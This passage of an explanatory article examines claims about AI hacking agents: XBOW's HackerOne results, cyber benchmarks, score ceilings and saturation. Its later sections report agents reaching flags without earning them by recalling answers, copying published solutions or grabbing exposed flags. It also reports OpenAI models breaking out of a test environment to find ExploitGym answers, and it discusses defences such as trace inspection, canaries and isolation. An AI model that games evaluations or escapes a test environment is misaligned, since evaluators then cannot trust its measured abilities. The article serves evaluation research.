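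XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue. Its own counts contradict this, since owners had not yet decided on 158 reports, and another 245 were informative or not applicable. The total also varies between accounts. *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where Dolan-Gavitt is a professor, gives 285 vulnerabilities. These may be a subset of the 1,060, but the school does not explain the difference.

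The severity figures have a similar problem. XBOW listed 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports over the previous 90 days, so a third were critical or high. It said that programme owners had assigned these ratings. The total is 885, but owners had accepted only 433 reports over the whole effort. More than 400 of the rated reports must have been duplicates, informative, not applicable or still undecided, so the 54 critical reports may not all be confirmed critical flaws.

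XBOW's staff reviewed the reports first, so none of these percentages measures the agent's unaided accuracy. The company has not published how many findings the staff discarded or how many targets the agent attacked without finding anything.

### The case against the ranking, and XBOW's reply

Most critics accepted that XBOW's agent found real flaws but doubted that they were difficult ones. Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He put XBOW's score at around 17, presumably meaning its HackerOne impact score, which runs from 1 to 50. The reporter called it a reputation score, but new HackerOne accounts start with 100 reputation points. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, looked at XBOW's profile and saw mostly "surface material" that automation finds easily.

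XBOW's choice of programmes may also have helped. Most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which generally don't pay for reports. People who live on bounties have little reason to spend time on them, so the agent probably faced weaker competition. A ranking by profit would have looked very different. De Moor told CyberScoop that the agent's bounties had not covered its running costs.

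Several people also objected that a company with staff and investors was competing against individuals. HackerOne partly agreed and separated individual researchers from AI-powered groups on its leaderboard, as *Hacking in the Age of AI* describes. In the same interview, Prins said that individual researchers still found most of the high-impact flaws. He gave no figures, and HackerOne has a commercial interest here. He was responding in part to the question of why a customer shouldn't hire an AI agent and skip the bounty programme.

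XBOW's best reply is that outsiders judged the reports. Programme owners had no reason to flatter XBOW, and accepting a false report would have made work for them. Their acceptance of 433 reports is strong evidence that the agent, together with its reviewers, could find many real flaws in live systems. It is much weaker evidence that the agent was the best hacker in the country, because showing that would require a ranking that accounted for difficulty. At least one finding was not trivial. It was a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and XBOW said it affected more than 2,000 machines.

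The other part of the reply concerns false alarms. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explained to a security conference why asking a language model whether a flaw is real works badly. He compared this to a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose one suspected flaw in 10,000 is real and a checker is right 99% of the time. Among a million suspected flaws, the checker would correctly flag 99 of the 100 real ones but wrongly flag 9,999 others, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

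XBOW therefore built validators, separate checks on each finding. In the version Dolan-Gavitt recommends, the agent must supply evidence, and ordinary code tests it. Prins particularly praised the validators because invented flaws had become a problem for HackerOne's customers. The "zero" in the talk's title is too strong, though. Dolan-Gavitt concedes in the slides that some of the checks suited to bug bounties let more false alarms through, and that a validator can mistake intended behaviour for a flaw. De Moor gave CyberScoop a false-positive rate of between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

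Validators also influence what an agent finds. Some flaws, such as a purchase step that a customer can abuse, are hard to confirm automatically because the checker would have to know what the business intended. In a separate XBOW project on open-source software, 46% of the 174 reported flaws were reflected cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser through a vulnerable website. Dolan-Gavitt said in the Hacker News discussion that XBOW's bounty reports also included many cross-site scripting flaws, mainly because such flaws are common. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd gave CyberScoop a different explanation, that flaws like these are relatively easy to test for and confirm automatically. Both explanations are probably true. An agent that reports mainly what it can prove will send few false alarms, but its record is weak evidence of how well it finds flaws that are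 harder to prove.

### What became of the 104 puzzles

To its credit, XBOW published its puzzles in November 2024 so that others could test their own systems. Waisman asked AI developers not to train on them and included a marker string to help keep them out of training data. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) reports that XBOW also withheld the official solutions, so the study's researchers had to solve 30 of the puzzles by hand to get reference answers.

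Other companies soon adopted the set as a shared measure and began to report near-perfect scores. Among those selling testing agents are FireCompass, Penetrify, which published Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN*, and Cobalt, with Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*. A competitor collected other results in pwnkit's *XBOW Analysis*. The conditions varied a good deal:

| System | Solved, out of 104 | Conditions |
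|---|---|---|
| XBOW, August 2024 | about 88 | Puzzles not yet public; number of attempts not given |
| MAPTA, an academic agent | 80 | GPT-5 |
| Shannon | 100 | Agent could read the source code |
| FireCompass | 100, or 104 with retries | No source code |
| Penetrify | 103 in its fast mode, 104 in slower ones | No source code |
| Cobalt | 103 | Agent tuned to the benchmark |

A general coding agent now does almost as well. Dhakal and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex on the puzzles with no security scaffold or special instructions. It averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result is higher than the 85% that XBOW announced in 2024, so if a vendor reports 92% today, most of that score may come from the third-party model it uses. A specialised scaffold can still raise the score. MAPTA's published 76.9% with GPT-5 is almost ten points above the Codex average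 with the same model, although the two teams ran their tests separately.

The benchmark is close to saturation, where scores are too near the maximum to distinguish between systems. With GPT-5.5, Codex solved 96 puzzles in each of two runs and 99 different puzzles across both, so it solved 93 both times and got different results on the other six. Apart from XBOW's own 2024 result, the vendors' scores in the table differ by at most four puzzles. Either luck or a few retries could explain that difference.

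pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) reports that 39 of the 104 puzzles failed to build in April 2026, mostly because they depended on old software packages that had moved to an archive. pwnkit's agent solved 45 puzzles on the unrepaired set, which is 43.3% of all 104, or 69.2% of the 65 that built. On a repaired copy, the agent had solved 91, or 87.5%, in at least one of 74 runs with varying settings. Repairs can explain at most 39 of the 46 extra successes, so at least seven must be due to the additional attempts or different settings. A vendor could honestly advertise any of the three percentages, so pwnkit advises buyers to ask which copy of the benchmark a vendor used, how many attempts it allowed, and whether it dropped broken puzzles from the total.

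Cobalt was unusually frank about how it reached 103, writing in 2026 that it had "gamed the system" by adjusting its agents' instructions, specialisms and criteria for success to suit the benchmark. As the score rose, the agents got worse at testing real applications, and Cobalt shelved the tuned version. It concluded that the score "doesn't actually matter", because any good tool should at least be able to find a planted flag in a small, undefended application. It also warned that models may have learned the answers in training.

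Cobalt's admission is more persuasive than its boast, since it had little to gain from reporting that its tuned agents had become worse testers. Still, it gave no figures for the decline, and it sells a service that combines agents with human testers, so it benefits if buyers distrust automated scores. It also overstates the benchmark's gaps. Cobalt says the puzzles never assess whether an agent can get around access controls, but Dhakal and colleagues count 15 puzzles that involve accessing data by changing a reference to it and 14 that involve privilege escalation. The puzzles do lack the many layers of user roles found in a large company's systems. Cobalt also called the exercise an "independent assessment" of its quality, although it ran the test itself using outside puzzles.

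Penetrify reports that XBOW now regards the benchmark as largely solved. XBOW has since used other measures, and XBOW (2026) compared Claude Mythos Preview with an earlier model by how many flaws each missed. Penetrify agrees that a score on the 104 puzzles means little today, although its own heading calls them "104 real pentests".

### Writing out the exact claim

An exact claim names the version of the system, the task, the population it was compared with, the denominator, the judge and the date. XBOW's two announcements supply most of these:

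| Part of the claim | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System version | XBOW's agent; models not named | XBOW's agent, with staff review; models not named |
| Task | Recover flags from web puzzles | Earn reputation points by reporting flaws in live systems |
| Population | Five professionals hired by XBOW | HackerOne participants listed under the US |
| Denominator | 104 puzzles; attempts not given | Nearly 1,060 reports; targets attacked and findings discarded not given |
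| Judge | The flag, in a test run by XBOW | Programme owners, through HackerOne's points system |
| Date | Published 5 August 2024 | Published June 2025; ranking period not given |

The first headline then becomes: "In a test that XBOW ran and published in August 2024, its agent solved about 88 of 104 new web puzzles, as many as the best of five professionals solved in 40 hours." The second becomes: "In June 2025, XBOW's agent, with staff reviewing its reports, had the most reputation points on HackerOne's US leaderboard, counted over an unstated period. Programmes had accepted 433 of its nearly 1,060 reports."

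Both are still impressive, and neither describes the product that XBOW sells now, because the company has changed the models inside it since.

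## Choosing the test targets

XBOW's two announcements measured different things, mainly because the first used puzzles and the second used live systems. Many other published figures come from a few shared benchmarks. This table compares six of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Defences | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 competition puzzles | An objective, files and sometimes a server to attack | The correct flag | Those in each puzzle | 100%, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
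| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | A description of the flaw, or nothing about it | Any one of eight kinds of damage | Those in each application | 13% at launch in 2025; OpenAI's later figures use 34 tasks |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws in real programs | Source code and a short description of the flaw | A crash that does not occur in the repaired version | Not tested, since a crash is enough | 85.6%, GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 |
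| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code | Source code, a description and the repair | 16 graded steps, ending in full control of the program | On | 100%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and Linux | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | A flag, reached through the specified flaw | Off by default | 48.5%, GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 |
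| BB Arena | 100 private web targets | No source code and no hints | Proof of all four stages of an attack | Those in each target | 22%, Claude Opus 5, November 2026 |

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a Cybench task consists of a description, starter files and an evaluator that compares the agent's answer with the real flag. Cybench also divides each task into smaller steps, and its leaderboard lists results with and without this guidance separately. A vendor that quotes a Cybench score should say whether the agent was given the steps.

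AI World reports that the hardest puzzles took expert human teams nearly 25 hours, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 17% of the set. Claude Opus 4.6 later solved about 100% with 30 attempts at each puzzle. Claude Mythos Preview needed only one attempt per puzzle, although Anthropic ran it on only 35 of the 40 puzzles.

A perfect Cybench score is now weak evidence that a product is special, because a general-purpose model can get one. A poor score would be more informative, since it would suggest that the product uses an old model or a scaffold that limits the model's performance.

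### Known vulnerabilities in real software

CVE-Bench is named after the public catalogue in which known flaws receive CVE numbers. The agent attacks a web application and succeeds if it does any one of eight things, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges. According to Steel.dev, which tracks AI benchmarks, the agent receives information about the flaw in the test's "one-day" setting but not in its "zero-day" setting. The best agent in the original paper solved up to 13% of the tasks.

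Later CVE-Bench scores are hard to compare with that 13%, and any score means little without the benchmark version, setting and number of tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI runs only 34 of the 40 applications and supplies neither a description nor the source code. A new version in January 2026 also replaced one of the eight success criteria.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger. It uses flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects and that developers later repaired. A typical flaw description is 24 words long, and a typical project has more than 1,100 files and nearly 390,000 lines of code. The agent has to find the relevant code and construct an input that triggers the flaw.

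A good CyberGym score supports the claim that an agent can reproduce a reported memory error in a large program. That is useful, because human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. But the benchmark covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it is poor evidence about web applications or mistakes in business logic. It also ends when the agent crashes the program, before an attacker would have gained anything.

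A little evidence suggests that CyberGym scores reflect ability beyond the benchmark itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects without telling them what to look for. GPT-5, which also did better on the benchmark, found 22 previously unknown flaws, and GPT-4.1 found 7. Two models are too few to establish a relationship between benchmark scores and the ability to find new flaws.

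### Exploit-building tasks

ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which both appeared in May 2026, start from a known flaw and require the agent to turn it into a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) states that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview when the company released the model a month earlier.

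*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses ordinary release versions of V8 with the usual protections switched on. The agent receives the patch for each flaw, like an attacker who studies a security update before everyone has installed it. Software grades the results without an AI judge.

The 16 graded steps let evaluators compare agents that never finish an exploit, but they also make the average score easy to misread. The first five steps cover reaching the flawed code and triggering the flaw. An agent that completed only those steps for all 41 flaws would score 31% without producing a working exploit. An agent that fully exploited 13 flaws and completed no steps on the other 28 would score 32% and be far more dangerous. Epoch AI charts the average, so readers also need the number of complete exploits. In the main test, Mythos Preview completed 18, and the publicly available models completed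 none. GPT-5.5 completed one when it ran in OpenAI's own scaffold.

Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes how ExploitGym grew out of CyberGym. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) includes 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent must retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code it should not be able to run. An AI judge then checks whether the agent used the specified flaw.

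Requiring agents to exploit the specified flaw lowers their scores and widens the gap between them. Within the two-hour limit, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210. When only exploits of the specified flaw counted, the totals fell to 157 and 120. Wang, Schiller and colleagues prefer the stricter count because it makes agents easier to compare and fits a defender's need to know how serious a particular flaw is. Someone worried about attackers might reasonably prefer to count all flags, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

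Those totals come from tests with standard protections off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on:

| Successes out of 898 | Protections off | Protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17%) | 45 (5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13%) | 21 (2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6%) | 3 (0.3%) |

If a vendor quotes an ExploitGym score without mentioning the protections, the score is probably from the easier test. The models also ran with their developers' safety filters off. When the researchers turned on OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, so the scores show what the model can do without filters, which is more than an ordinary customer could do with it.

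The mix of targets also affects how models rank. Mythos Preview was well ahead overall, but it exploited only 12 of the Linux kernel flaws, while GPT-5.5 exploited 22. More than half of the benchmark consists of ordinary programs, which favours a model that is good at exploiting those. A benchmark with more kernel flaws could have put GPT-5.5 first.

The two benchmarks also give very different results for the same model on the same software. Mythos Preview fully exploited 44% of ExploitBench's V8 flaws with protections on, but only 21% of ExploitGym's V8 flaws with protections off, which should be easier. The gap is most likely due to the choice of flaws. ExploitBench's are known or strongly suspected to allow a full exploit, while many of ExploitGym's may not. ExploitBench also supplies the fix for each flaw and limits the number of turns instead of the time.

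Test conditions need checking even when scores come from the same benchmark. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95% on ExploitGym, almost twice the 13% in the original paper. A longer time limit may account for some of the difference, since the paper allowed two hours and OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra mentions a six-hour limit. Sources also disagree slightly about the original test, in which Anthropic ran Mythos Preview's trials itself. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, whereas Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions.

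### Black-box labs and networks

BB Arena's targets, called labs, put the agent in much the same position as a penetration tester who knows only a web address. Each attack has four stages, and BB Arena counts a lab as solved only if the agent proves all four. Every model runs in the same scaffold and gets a second attempt at the labs it fails.

This all-or-nothing rule affects the ranking. MiMo V2.6 Pro solved 12 labs and Qwen4 Max solved 9, but Qwen4 Max completed more stages, 132 against 117. If BB Arena gave partial credit, as ExploitBench does, the two models would change places. The stricter rule is better for estimating how often an attack would succeed, while counting stages is better for seeing whether a weak model is improving.

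Each lab is still a single target, whereas tests on simulated networks also require an agent to move between machines and carry out a long plan. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-step scenarios, counts only runs that reach the final objective. In the results Epoch AI lists, Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. OpenAI uses a much more lenient rule for its own 15 simulated networks, counting one as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

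Success on a simulated network doesn't show that an agent could get past a working security team. The UK AI Security Institute's networks had no active defenders or security tools in April 2026, according to The Decoder. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that OpenAI's newest models had beaten the institute's hardest network by December.

### How much the agent is told

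In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The model exploited 87% of them when given their published descriptions, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. A report that gave only one of these results could therefore make the model seem either very good or very bad at hacking.

CyberGym can measure this effect on a larger scale because it tests agents with four levels of information. At Level 0, the agent gets only the source code. Level 1, the standard test, adds a description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and Level 3 adds the fix. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at Level 0 and about 9% at Level 1, and did considerably better again at the higher levels.

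The Level 0 figure probably understates how many flaws the agent found. If it finds a different flaw that nobody has fixed, both the old and repaired versions crash and the agent scores nothing, even though a security team would value the discovery.

Newer models depend less on being told what to look for. In ExploitGym, 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 came through a flaw other than the one described. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the specified one. The models may already have known about some flaws in old software, so these results don't purely reflect discovery. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is stronger. OpenAI reports that during a test on recent V8 flaws, it found and used two that were previously unknown.

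Unaided work is still harder, though. The best model in BB Arena's ranking failed to solve 78 of the 100 labs. A buyer who wants an agent to examine unfamiliar systems should give more weight to results like this than to a high score at CyberGym's Level 1. Most companies still publish Level 1 scores, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

### Why the maximum may be below 100%

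Some benchmark tasks are impossible, or possible only by luck. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. The benchmark's creators used GPT-4.1 to remove uninformative descriptions, and when people checked 300 of the remaining tasks, a similar share, 96%, passed. GPT-5.5-Cyber's score of 85.6% is about 90% of Epoch AI's maximum.

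ExploitGym has a much lower ceiling because its creators used real flaws without first confirming that each one could lead to a full exploit, and they don't have a known solution for every task. They told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the flaws would let an agent reach the goal with protections off. Epoch AI uses 65%, or about 584 of the 898 tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 200 tasks. Its raw score is 200 ÷ 898, or 22%. Its adjusted score, which counts only the achievable tasks, is 200 ÷ 584, or 34%. The creators' full range of estimates would put the adjusted score between 32% and 37%. Vendors can legitimately report either score if they label it, but comparing one company's adjusted score with another's raw score would be a serious mistake.

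The ceiling matters more as scores rise. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports a score that is about three-quarters of what is possible under the estimated 65% ceiling, though the raw figure suggests that the model fails half the time. The result also helps to check the estimate, because at least 48.5% of the tasks must be achievable if the grading is right. With protections on, fewer flaws would permit a full exploit, so the ceiling for that test must be lower, but no estimate of it has been published.

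A ceiling affects how much room is left for improvement, and therefore how to interpret a small lead near the top. It doesn't change which of two agents is ahead on the same test.

### How saturation hides differences

A benchmark of 100 tasks might have 90 that are easy for any modern agent, 5 that are broken and 5 that are very hard. An agent that solves only the easy tasks would score 90%, and one that also solves all the hard tasks would score 95%. The second agent may be far more capable, but it would lead by only five points. A vendor could also gain five points by tuning its agent to the quirks of the grading software, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone which had happened.

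The best systems scored about 20% on CyberGym when it launched in June 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026. depthfirst, a security company, reports that several companies now claim more than 90%. It found that some apparent failures came from the testing software or from descriptions that didn't match the repair, and it argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may mean very little. Epoch AI thinks its own 95% ceiling on scores may be too high. CyberGym's instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must trigger the specified flaw, and Anthropic found that leading models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts.

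This made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hard to compare. On CyberGym the two were 1.3 points apart. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had 31% more successes, and in ExploitBench's main test it completed 18 exploits while GPT-5.5 completed none. Epoch AI concluded that nearly saturated tests had hidden a real gap, which also appears in its combined index of cyber benchmarks. Part of the contrast may instead arise because CyberGym tests whether an agent can trigger a flaw, while the newer benchmarks test whether it can exploit one.

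The newer benchmarks are also becoming outdated quickly. Results on ExploitBench went from 18 complete exploits out of 41 to a perfect score in about four months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Constantin, had warned that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". The date of a vendor's score can therefore matter almost as much as the score itself. A score of 40% on ExploitGym would have been by far the best in the world in May 2026, but by November at least two OpenAI models had scored higher.

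### Public and private tasks

Developers can tune their agents to a public benchmark, as Cobalt did with XBOW's puzzles. The benchmark's tasks and solutions can also end up in a model's training data. Private tasks prevent most of this, but BB Arena sells similar labs for training, and a developer that bought them could gain useful practice without seeing the test labs.

Secrecy makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI could estimate a ceiling for CyberGym because its descriptions are public, and for ExploitGym because its creators had published enough for outsiders to know what to ask. Nobody outside BB Arena can do the same for its labs. If 20 of the 100 were broken, Claude Opus 5 would have solved 22 of 80 working labs. XBOW's internal web benchmark has the same problem. Epoch AI included the benchmark's results in its combined index but could not confirm further details with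 XBOW.

Some benchmarks make compromises. CVE-Bench publishes its code but keeps the reference exploits private. ExploitBench publishes its code and the transcripts of the publicly available models, so outsiders can check both the grading and the runs for errors. ExploitGym's difficulty partly protects it from memorisation, because complete solutions to many of its tasks don't exist anywhere.

Evaluators can also use flaws newer than the model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company worried that GPT-6 Astra might have seen material about ExploitBench's flaws, so the company built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

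That fall can't all be attributed to memorisation, because the new test counts only complete exploits and includes official releases of Chrome as well as V8. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the 20 flaws may not permit a full exploit. It also attributes part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to a limit of 300 turns, and says the model reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Still, the lower scores show that a perfect score on the public benchmark did not guarantee success on the latest flaws. To its credit, OpenAI published the 39% alongside the 100%, but outsiders can't inspect the 20 tasks.

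Publishing new test tasks lets other researchers repeat the test, but it also lets developers train future models on those tasks. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues updated SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They used 12 cases reported after the training data of every tested model ended, and released the data and testing software with the results. Mythos Preview had already exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, so the new set was too easy to measure any improvement over that model.

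## Checking that a success was earned

Even a new, well-chosen task can give a misleading result. Capture-the-flag scoring checks only whether the agent submits the correct flag, so an agent can succeed without carrying out the intended attack. It may remember the flag from its training data, guess it, find a published solution online, or find a copy that the task's designers left exposed by mistake.

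Telling these cases apart requires the trace, the full record of what the agent did and saw. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes two successes that ordinary scoring gives full marks, though neither agent earned them. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to analyse, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there.

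### Tracing flags back to exploits

Milner and colleagues built CTF-ABACUS, a system that works out from a trace how the agent got its flag. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks, including Cybench. Every model ran in the same research scaffold, with a $3 spending limit per attempt.

CTF-ABACUS puts the agent's actions in time order and pairs each one with its output. An AI judge labels every action with a phase of a penetration test and a standard technique. The system then looks for the first action that actually exploits the target and the first appearance of the flag. A success counts as genuine if the target revealed the flag after an exploit, and as an "undemonstrated exploit" if the target revealed it without one. People examined all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's own reasoning.

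The agents recovered 1,056 flags in total:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | about 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in reasoning, confirmed by people | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed flag, with no exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked during the run, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Across the benchmarks, the share with a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87%. Whether the successes in the second row of the table were earned is debatable, because a model that correctly works out an answer in its reasoning has arguably solved the puzzle, even if it never attacked anything. If those successes count, agents earned about 84% of the flags.

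Contamination accounted for surprisingly few of the unearned successes. Agents found exposed flags almost nine times as often as they recalled or looked up an answer, which suggests that most unearned successes came from faults in the puzzles or their set-up. But only five puzzles exposed the flag to all six models, so few were simply broken. On 40% of the 196 puzzles that at least one model solved, some models demonstrated an exploit and others did not.

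When Milner and colleagues counted only demonstrated exploits, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. These must be percentage points of all attempts, because 27% of the flags lacked a demonstrated exploit, so the relative fall must average about 27%. Agents recovered a flag in roughly three-quarters of their attempts and demonstrated an exploit in a little over half.

The stricter scoring also changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.60 across all the benchmarks combined, 0.88 on Cybench, and −0.06 on puzzles from the training site Hack The Box. With only six models, a few swaps between models with close scores can produce a low correlation, and here every model lost a similar amount. The result is a good reason to distrust small leads, but it is weaker evidence that a poor model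 would overtake a much better one.

Simpler checks did not work. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword search on the command that first produced each flag, but it marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the genuine ones as suspect. Depending on what came before it, the same command can be part of a careful analysis in one run and reveal the answer by luck in another.

### How far to trust an AI judge

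Milner and colleagues used two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because few people have time to read more than a thousand traces. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models being tested, which is one reason to have a second judge from another company. The two judges gave similar results overall.

Security researchers then re-judged 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the successes it had judged genuine and 86.7% of the exploits it had judged undemonstrated. Those percentages fit 72 of 77 cases and 13 of 15, so the second figure depends on very few cases. Taken at face value, these rates imply that the system wrongly accepted about 50 flags and wrongly rejected about 20. Correcting both errors would lower the share of demonstrated exploits from 73% to about 70%, which hardly affects the main finding. Errors of this size matter more when two models have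 close scores or when someone wants a verdict on one puzzle.

CTF-ABACUS also worked without reference solutions, which was probably a handicap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that AI reviewers became significantly more reliable on security puzzles when they received the intended solution. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models. While developing its system, it used deliberately "overzealous" reviewers, because people could discard false alarms but would never see a case that the software missed.

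Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that their AI judge did well on short traces but overlooked signs of cheating in traces with more than 100 messages. They added a pattern search to catch what the judge missed, and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

An AI judge that checks an agent's record may itself be unreliable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reading a record for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The paper still recommends that people label a separate sample and that evaluators publish the judge's error rates. That seems right, because readers need those rates to know how far to trust the judge's results.

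Reading traces can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed a customer-service benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Once they removed those tasks, the average score of 13 agents on a strict measure of consistency rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. In security testing, the usual causes of an unfairly low score are safety refusals and faulty tools. AISI found both when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests.

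### Reused puzzles and live competitions

Milner and colleagues found little recall or lookup, but other tests have found much more. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared how the same agents performed on old puzzles and in five live competitions in 2025, where solutions could not yet have been published. Their system entered all the agents through one team account, hid each agent's successes from the others, and passed on only the first correct flag for each puzzle to the competition. This kept the agents independent without filling the human scoreboard with extra teams.

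The agents used three models that are now well out of date (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in two scaffolds, with up to three attempts at each puzzle. On average, they solved 14.4% of 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of competition puzzles from 2017 to 2023, but only 6.3% of the live puzzles.

Contamination is an obvious explanation, since many of the old puzzles have published solutions that predate the models' training. The live puzzles may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues found the two sets broadly comparable on the difficulty weights that the website CTFtime gives to competitions, but they acknowledge that these weights are coarse and call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive". The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but that result also calls for caution, because the percentages imply that each combination of model and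 scaffold solved only 9 to 17 live puzzles.

In a second, more direct experiment, Lee and colleagues gave one of the scaffolds a web search tool, and its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Human competitors search the web too, so they didn't count searching in itself as cheating. But the traces showed the agent seeking out an existing answer in 71 cases. It copied the flag in 63 of these and used a published solution in the other 8. The two success rates are consistent with 68 and 130 solved puzzles out of 540, a gain of 62, so copying could account for the whole improvement.

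Lee and colleagues also told agents without web search not to use prior knowledge about the specific puzzle, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute much of the original score to remembered solutions. But the instruction may also have made the agents avoid using general knowledge that was allowed, so the fall is weaker evidence of contamination than the copied flags.

### When the agent attacks the test

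In any kind of exam, an agent could look up an answer instead of working it out. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra problem with security tests. They measure how well an agent finds and exploits weaknesses, and the testing system is itself software with weaknesses. If the target is a well-defended program and the test runs on an average computer, breaking the test may be easier than breaking the target. The paper concludes that the test environment has to be more secure than the target.

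Their example is a fictional benchmark, but a real case soon followed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were attempting ExploitGym and had worked out that the company Hugging Face held the solutions.

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish between protections inside the agent, such as training it to follow rules, and protections around it. They argue that benchmarks rely too much on the first kind, and suggest several remedies:

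- **Isolation.** The evaluator keeps the answers and the scoring software where the agent has no access to them. Full isolation makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. CAISI's compromise for security tests is to allow software installation and a list of approved sites.
- **Canary values.** The evaluator hides random strings in places that an honest solver has no reason to look. If the agent reproduces one, its score is not trustworthy. A canary gives no warning about places where nobody put one.
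- **Fresh tasks.** The evaluator replaces old tasks regularly, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index, and keeps a stable set for comparisons over time.
- **Inspection of traces.** The evaluator records the agent's actions, ideally with monitoring software that runs outside the agent's environment.

They also suggest having an agent try to cheat by compromising the benchmark. If it can't do so with, say, $10,000 of computing, the evaluator treats the benchmark as secure enough, though they concede that this is no guarantee.

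No single remedy prevents every kind of unearned success. Fresh tasks keep agents from recalling answers and isolation keeps them from looking answers up, but neither would have removed the 151 exposed flags that Milner and colleagues found, because the agents reached those flags through the puzzles themselves. Only inspecting the traces or doing a trial run with a cheating agent would have revealed them.

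### How often agents cheat

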